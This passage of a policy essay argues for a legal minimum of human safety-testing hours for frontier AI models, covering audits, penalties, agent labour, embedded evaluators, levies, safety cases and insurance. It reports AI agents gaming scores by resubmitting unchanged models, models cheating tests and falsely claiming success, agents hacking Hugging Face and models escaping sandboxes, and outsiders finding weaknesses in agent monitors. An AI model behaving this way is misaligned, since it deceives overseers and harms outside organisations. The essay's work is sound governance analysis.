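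The required hours could rise with a model's training computation, its capability, the number of releases or the company's research budget. Capability is the most closely related to danger, but a developer could lower its own requirement by testing the model less thoroughly. Counting releases encourages developers to describe new models as updates, and a research budget reflects the company's wealth rather than the danger of its model. Training computation is the most practical choice because developers near existing legal thresholds already have to calculate it. They would also want this figure to be low, so the seven principles apply to it as written.

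The required hours can rise more slowly than computation. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold increase in the harm from a missed flaw raised the best amount of testing by only about 4,600 hours. A rule might therefore require 4,000 hours for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and another 4,000 for each tenfold increase. This assumes that potential harm grows roughly in line with computation, which nobody has established. Also, if a developer learned to train an equally capable model with half the computation, the rule would require about 1,200 fewer hours of testing, although the model would be no safer. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing such standards quarterly or half-yearly, which would help if the regulator had enough staff.

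Updates need a separate rule, which could add up all further training since the last full round of testing and require a new round once the total passed a set share of the computation used in the original training. Casper and colleagues warn that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model, so the share would have to be small. They also mention regulating developers or families of similar models instead of single models. This would avoid repeating nearly identical tests but could let a dangerous variant through with little separate testing.

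### When the hours count

A staffing average taken over a long period can hide days with too few staff, as it did in US nursing homes. *Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020), a review by the US health department's inspector general, compared daily payroll records from 12,862 homes with federal requirements for nurses on duty. Seven per cent of the homes reported at least 30 days below a required level, and 65 per cent of all such days fell at weekends. The government's public ratings used quarterly averages, so families choosing a home could not see these gaps. Among homes with the top rating for registered nurses, the fifth with the least consistent staffing fell below the level for that rating on 42 per cent of days.

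An annual total for AI testing would allow a similar pattern. A developer could do most of its testing on a minor model in the spring and rush a major one out in the autumn. The law should set the minimum for each model and require weekly records. It could also require developers to spend at least half of the hours on the version they will release, and to spread the rest over training, when testers have more time to follow up odd results. But "the version" would be hard to define, because a strict definition would make developers repeat tests after trivial late changes and a loose one would let them test one model and release another.

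### Who checks the records

An AI law could copy several features of the nursing home payroll system, which requires homes to use payroll and other auditable data, report in a uniform format and give each worker's category. But as of 2020 the government did not use the data to enforce its daily requirements, and the inspector general did not conclude that any home had broken the law, because the records left out unpaid hours that salaried nurses may have worked. An AI law could avoid this problem by counting only recorded hours, so that a company could not defend a shortfall by claiming that its engineers had done unrecorded testing.

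Payroll records don't show what a salaried engineer worked on, but other records can help. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, to estimate how much of its research AI performs. An auditor could compare timesheets with similar records and look for people who reported a week of testing but discussed only a product launch. AI could help read the records, though Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic is itself concerned about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

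Auditors could also repeat a sample of the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. If developers had to keep the code and data for each logged test, an auditor could use a similar system to check, with little effort, whether many of the tests had happened as described, though not whether they were worth running.

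A recent review by METR suggests that outsiders can get the necessary access. METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It was studying how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, but an audit of testing hours would need similar access. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail that METR could publish. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

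That is a reasonable argument for keeping some details from the public, but not from a regulator. The law should require the regulator to choose the auditor and receive the full report, with redactions only in the published version. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They might notice padding that a visiting auditor would miss. But under a voluntary scheme they are there at the company's invitation, and people who work alongside a team for months may become reluctant to accuse it of cheating.

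### A penalty without a cliff

In 2018 the US government began giving its lowest staffing rating to any nursing home that reported seven or more days in a quarter with no registered nurse. A day with only one hour of registered-nurse time did not count towards the seven, even though eight hours were required. Over the year, the number of homes that reached seven days fell by 27 per cent, while 7 per cent more homes reported days with some registered-nurse time but less than eight hours. HHS OIG thought staffing had improved overall, but noted that these homes avoided the penalty while apparently still falling short of the requirement.

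A charge for each missing hour would avoid this cliff. If an hour of testing costs $250 and the auditor finds half of the missing hours, the charge has to exceed $500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the auditor finds only one relabelled hour in five, the charge has to exceed $1,250. A charge of $2,000 would cover both cases with some margin.

The company should also have to complete the required hours before it releases the model, because a fine a year later doesn't help people the model has already harmed. The same condition should apply before the company uses the model widely in its own work, because a dangerous system can do damage there too. Blocking a new version could delay a security fix, so the law would need a narrow exception for urgent repairs. That exception would give companies a reason to describe more updates as urgent.

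### Should an AI agent's hour count?

According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If a law counted an agent's hour as a human hour, these agents could meet the 9,210-hour minimum from the worked example in about 18 minutes.

OpenAI reported that until June 2026, its agents' total running time was below the total working time of people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. A team of 100 testers would need about 11 and a half working days to supply 9,210 hours. If they used agents at OpenAI's mid-August rate and the law counted the agents' hours, they would need less than three working days.

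Agents are also much cheaper than people. In an experiment on automated safety research (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) spent about $4 an hour to run each agent's AI model and paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 9,210 hours would cost about $37,000 from agents and $1.38 million from people. Few companies would pay for people if a rule counted both kinds of hour equally.

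A law could discount AI agents' hours, for example by counting 50 of them as one human hour, but nobody knows the right rate. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much AI would have to help its staff to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate was about ten times as much as AI then did. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up their work about 40 times, and guesses that five times would be enough. Any rate set in law would also become outdated whenever a better model appeared.

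### How good agents are at safety work

Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could repair ten known kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

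The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on a test that the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison.

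Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72 per cent. gentic.news reports an even wider difference between AI and humans in an earlier Anthropic project, where Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap and two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents used 800 hours of computing, which cost about $18,000.

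These results are mostly about fixing problems that people had already built tests for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Safety testers are supposed to find such failures, so the experiment gives little reason to replace their hours with agent hours. It does suggest that agents could do much of the repetitive work, leaving people more time to look for unfamiliar dangers.

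The agents also cheated occasionally. The monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. A law that counted agent hours would have credited these reruns as work. The true rate may be higher, because the program that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents and may have missed the same things.

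Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such errors are hard to catch because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model that it is being tested. And because copies of a model share the same training, they are likely to share blind spots. If ten independent testers each have an even chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If ten copies of a model share the same blind spot, all ten could miss it half the time, however many hours they run.

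Bowkis and colleagues are making an argument about future safety research, not measuring today's testing, but they cite some current warning signs. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases. An agent may therefore report thorough testing that it hasn't done.

### Three ways to count AI labour

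The simplest approach is to count only human hours. Developers could use as many agents as they liked, but the agents' running time would not reduce the hours required from people. This would remove the 18-minute loophole without needing an exchange rate. But a person could still start an overnight run, return in the morning and record an hour of "supervision", or paste an agent's analysis into a log. If agents eventually become better than people at finding dangers, the rule would also make companies pay for less effective work.

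A separate minimum for computing power would recognise automated testing without treating it as human labour, but whether a company met it could depend on how the law defined the total. Anthropic's figures for one week of July 2026 put safety work at about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the part used for research driven by AI. Anthropic would therefore fail a 10 per cent minimum based on the first total and pass one based on the second. News reports also differ on what the share covers, with Mint describing it as "safety work" and Ghaffary as "safety monitoring". According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computation.

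The law could instead require a person to review each finding. The workload would then depend heavily on what counts as a finding. One of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If a person had to spend 15 minutes on every flagged transcript, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a week, or 625 full-time staff. Spending two hours on each of the 50 serious cases would take the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and reviewers under that kind of pressure may approve whatever they see.

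A review requirement also adds staff time for every case the software flags, so a company has a reason to set its software to flag fewer. Reviewers who see only flagged cases never learn what the software missed, so they could also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. A sample of 300 would include at least one transcript with a problem 95 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts had one, but would almost certainly include none if only one in 100,000 did.

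For now, the best combination is a minimum number of human hours, separate reporting of the computing power and agent time used for testing, and human review of serious findings plus a random sample. The reporting matters because outsiders know little. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. After a few years of compulsory reports, a regulator could set a sensible minimum for computing power. An expiry date on the human-hours minimum would make legislators reconsider it as agents improve.

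### A model clause

A short clause can combine these choices. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A developer must test each covered model adequately for its risks. It must not release the model, or use it for internal work other than testing, until people have completed the minimum hours. Completing them is not proof of adequate testing.
2. The minimum is 4,000 hours for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, plus 4,000 for each tenfold increase. The developer must repeat the testing once further training exceeds 5 per cent of the original computation.
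3. Only designing, running and analysing tests for the dangers listed in regulations, and retesting after repairs, count towards the minimum. Tests that the developer also uses to advertise the model or improve its general abilities do not count.
4. People with at least a year's experience of testing AI models for danger must work half of the hours, and external evaluators a quarter. Each listed danger must receive at least a tenth of the hours, and the version for release at least half.
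5. An hour counts once, and only if a named person worked it and recorded it within a week, with the model version, the danger and the result. Time when software runs unattended does not count.
6. People must review every finding that the software rates as serious and a random sample of its other results. The developer must report the computing power and agent time used for testing.
7. An auditor chosen by the regulator must check the records against payroll and system logs across the whole corporate group, and give the regulator an unredacted report. The developer must pay $2,000 for each hour by which the total that the auditor accepts falls short of the minimum.
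8. The developer must report its hours of other safety work and explain any fall. The clause expires after three years.

Paragraph 4 sets a separate requirement for each danger, which prevents a company from spending nearly all its hours on the danger that is easiest to test. This resembles the scoring in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where an agent got zero overall unless its method improved results on every safety test. The share for external evaluators brings in newcomers, who seemed to help in Korean audits.

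| Method of evasion | How the clause limits it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling product work | A closed list that excludes tests with a commercial use | Product tests whose commercial use the company hides |
| Counting people twice, or part-timers as full-time | Named hours that count once | Little, if the auditor also sees contractors' records |
| Using cheap testers | An experience requirement for half the hours | Experienced people who test badly |
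| Counting agents | Human hours only | People who record an agent's work as their own |
| Staffing up for an inspection | Weekly records and a minimum for each model | Little |
| Calling a new model an update | A running total of further training | Updates that add new tools but little training |
| Inventing hours | Comparison with system logs | Small daily exaggerations |
| Cutting other safety work | Reports on that work | Cuts that the company is willing to explain |
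| Padding | Minimums for each danger and for outsiders | Most of it |

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, so it must spend 8,000 hours on safety testing, and it logs 8,400. The auditor finds that 1,500 of these went on coding tests that the company quotes in its advertisements, 1,000 on moderating users' content, and 900 on software running unattended overnight. That leaves 5,000 valid hours. The company saved $750,000 by not working the other 3,000 required hours, but it now owes $6 million. Even if the auditor had found only half of the 3,400 invalid hours, the company would have owed $2.6 million.

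But the company owes nothing if its staff work all 8,000 hours and spend the last 3,000 repeating tests they know the model will pass, because every entry still has a name, a date, a danger and a result. The auditor could reject hours that repeat an earlier test without a good reason, but would then have to judge which repetitions were worthwhile. That takes the testing expertise that the regulator lacked when it chose to count hours.

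## What does such a rule cost, and would another instrument do better?

Testers' wages would be a small part of what a minimum-hours rule costs a frontier developer. Under the model clause, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations needs 8,000 hours of testing, which would cost $2 million at $250 an hour. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Testing four such models a year would cost $8 million, at most 4 per cent of Anthropic's average yearly investment. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, each week of delay would cost 25 times as much as the testing. A company can shorten the delay by assigning more testers, if it can find them.

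### Too few testers

There is no reliable count of the people qualified to test frontier models. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on AI safety. A film is a weak source for these figures, and the safety count may include researchers who have never tested a model for danger.

Demand is easier to estimate. If five developers each released four models a year of the size described above, the model clause would require 160,000 hours, or 80 full-time equivalents. At least 40 of these would have to be experienced testers, and external evaluators would have to supply 20. With 15 developers, the total would be 240 full-time equivalents, more than the film's figure for the whole field.

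A sudden requirement could lead developers to hire testers from one another, or from the non-profits that check their work. Hiring from the non-profits would do more damage, because the developers' reported hours would rise while outsiders' ability to challenge them fell. The best response is to phase in the minimum, as Korea did by capping yearly increases in standard audit hours. The supply of testers can grow if employers know that demand is coming, and money is already available. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for 284,000 hours at $250 each, although METR has much else to fund. But a newcomer needs a year to gain the experience that the clause requires, so in its first year the minimum would mostly move experienced testers between employers.

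### Small developers, and the minimum as a norm

A fixed number of hours burdens small companies most. At $250 an hour, 4,000 hours would take 5 per cent of a $20 million research budget but only 0.03 per cent of a $3 billion one. The clause spares the smallest companies by applying only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which a company with $20 million could not afford. It would still burden medium-sized developers, which would also have to set up secure test systems, keep auditable records and write their first tests. These costs depend little on a company's size. Shared tests and facilities would be better than an exemption, since a small company can also train a dangerous model. As computing power gets cheaper, the threshold will cover smaller companies unless the regulator raises it.

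A minimum can also become the normal amount. If the law requires 8,000 hours, a developer that would have chosen 15,000 may find it hard to justify the other 7,000 to investors. Similarly, Korean auditors who had worked more than the published average cut their hours. Courts could reinforce the effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that negligence cases in practice tend to compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practices. If an industry settled at the legal minimum, courts could come to treat that minimum as reasonable care.

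However, norms also form without a law. External evaluators had about a week with some of Anthropic's models in 2025, and competition could easily have made a week the standard. A legal minimum does harm by becoming the norm only if it is lower than what most developers would otherwise choose. To avoid setting it too low, the regulator would need to know how many hours developers already spend on safety testing.

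### When the testing does the damage

In 2026 some of the tests themselves caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, and had then entered the systems of real organisations. In the prospectus for its share offering, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic also describes models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.)

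More hours of the usual testing would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model's final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it wants deeper access to developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it. The same criticism applies to the model clause, which reserves half of all hours for the version that the company releases.

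A higher minimum could increase the number of accidents. If one hacking test in 500 leads to a sandbox escape, a developer that runs 1,000 tests a year should expect two escapes, and doubling the tests would double the escapes. If engineers first checked each sandbox and cut the rate to one in 5,000, running 2,000 tests a year would lead to about one escape every two and a half years. The clause's closed list should therefore include checking that a test environment is sealed, and the law should forbid dangerous tests until someone outside the team has made that check.

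External evaluation also carries a smaller risk, which is that each organisation with access to a model gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August. Attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the regulator would have to see

A minimum-hours rule requires the regulator to know who did what work and for how long. Other instruments depend on different facts, some of which are much harder to establish.

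| Instrument | What the regulator must be able to observe | Could it replace a floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety staffing | Staff and hours, as with a floor | No, but it supplies the figures for setting one |
| Mandatory external evaluation | The evaluators' time, access and independence | Only if the law also sets minimum time and access |
| A levy that pays for testers | The company's revenue or computing power | Largely, for testing by outsiders |
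| A safety case | Whether the argument and its evidence are sound | Yes, if the regulator has enough expert reviewers |
| Liability | The harm, its cause and often the care taken | Only for harms that a company can pay for |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether the company holds adequate cover | Yes, if insurers offered enough cover |
| A duty of reasonable care | What a careful developer would have done | Not until courts or regulators have settled that |

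Disclosure is the cheapest of these instruments to introduce. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large online platforms report the staff they assign to moderating content. AI companies disclose much less about testing, and do so voluntarily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. An outsider could not tell from this whether the testers had worked for 50 hours or 5,000. Even disclosing exact hours may change little without an average for comparison, as in Korean audits.

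### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

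Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is at the highest of three levels of access the company is developing. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Even deep access may leave the public with little evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

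OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November, with different terms for each. Apollo Research will send six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If they work full time, they will supply about 4,160 hours, slightly more than the illustrative 4,000-hour floor. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

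The fourth organisation, Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff, may request redactions and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a law could require every evaluator to do the same at almost no cost.

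Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the evaluators are credible and their work is valuable, but agrees that their access does not meet Altman's pledge.

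The number of researchers is a constraint, as well as their access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, criticised Anthropic's arrangement, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and wanted the number to grow with the models' capability (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people supply about 12,000 hours a year, three times a 4,000-hour floor, but that may still be too little to examine a whole company.

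The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack involved far less labour. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site, or 144 hours in total if each worked eight hours a day. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

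Small teams can still find a great deal. In March, a single METR employee spent three weeks (roughly 120 hours) attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. In October, two people from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI with similar success, also over three weeks (roughly 240 hours between them). Skilled outsiders are therefore worth having even in small numbers, but a short review that finds several weaknesses gives little idea of how many remain.

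A law that required external evaluation without specifying time or access would let a company comply with a two-day visit. The law should therefore set minimums for evaluators' hours and access. These minimums could apply to each company instead of each model. METR took a company-level approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

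### Who pays the evaluators

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would let a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*), but such an effect would be hard to detect.

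Under a levy, developers would pay into a public fund, which the regulator would use to hire testers or appoint independent ones. A levy of 0.02 per cent on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $20 million, enough for 80,000 hours at $250 an hour. The regulator would have to verify only the companies' revenue, which accountants already audit. Developers would gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety testing, because they would no longer count the hours. US meat inspection works in much the same way, with government-employed inspectors.

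In his account of insurance, Trout criticises funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel, because a careless oil company pays the same rate as a careful one. This suggests a weakness in a testing fund financed by a flat levy. The oil fund compensates victims, while a testing fund would pay for finding problems, but the levy would still give developers no reason to do more testing of their own, and only they are present throughout training. The fund would also need legal rights of access and salaries high enough to compete with AI companies. It could replace a minimum for external testing hours, but probably not one for the developer's own hours.

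### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer bears the burden of proof but chooses its own methods, so it could adopt a better test immediately. In principle this is a better instrument than a minimum-hours rule, because the regulator judges whether the testing supports the conclusion.

Reviewing a case takes expertise, however, as METR's review of an Anthropic risk report showed. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from AI systems automating its research was low enough, relying partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully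 automating it.

Some of those faults reflect too little work, since a larger and better-designed survey takes more people and time. A generalist official might have accepted the report, and METR's objections would have changed nothing if the company had been free to ignore them. A safety case could replace minimum hours if a regulator had reviewers as good as METR's and could block a release. Until then, the minimum could apply by default, and a company could use a safety case to win an exemption like the one for reactor crews.

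### Liability and insurance

With liability, the regulator doesn't have to judge tests in advance, and the approach has gained support since the summer. The Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley has outlined a bill that would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and a House Democrat has drafted one that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. In November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

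These efforts could make developers more careful about ordinary harm, but they do less about a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Compulsory insurance might help there. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer inspects the company, charges more for worse risks or refuses cover. Trout argues that insurers can do this well for catastrophes, and gives the example of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what it finds.

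For frontier AI, Trout recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar body that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Such an insurer could set its own testing minimum and change it yearly without a new law. However, Trout warns that under negligence law a monopoly insurer may help the worst developers reach the industry standard but have little interest in raising it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his research.

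At present no insurer sells enough cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Other insurers are withdrawing, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

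Small policies also give insurers little reason to demand testing. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage, and testers find flaws at the speed and cost in the earlier worked example. The expected loss to society is $10 million per untested model, which would justify about 7,000 hours of testing. An insurer that owes at most $50 million expects to lose only $50,000, less than any useful amount of testing would cost. Compulsory insurance could replace a floor only with far larger policies, which may require government backing.

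### A duty of reasonable care

The duty of care that US senators debated in September would have combined several of these instruments. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers had taken reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

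Even then, the proposal was unlikely to pass, because President Trump said that existing powers were adequate. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Congress then stayed out of session until after the November elections, and no federal duty of care has become law. Part of the industry is now pressing for regulation. At the end of November Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*).

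A duty of care adapts to new dangers better than a fixed number of hours, but a minimum number would give companies and officials a starting point until they knew what the duty required. The government auditors would need minimum staffing too, because the Commerce Department couldn't fully use a power to test every model if it had staff for only one or two.

The details of a federal compromise could also decide whether anyone ever tries requiring a minimum number of hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September draft would have overridden state AI laws, though Rozen's sources said this applied only to laws on certain risks. If Congress passed a duty of care on those terms and left "reasonable" undefined, it could prevent states from setting a minimum while setting none itself.
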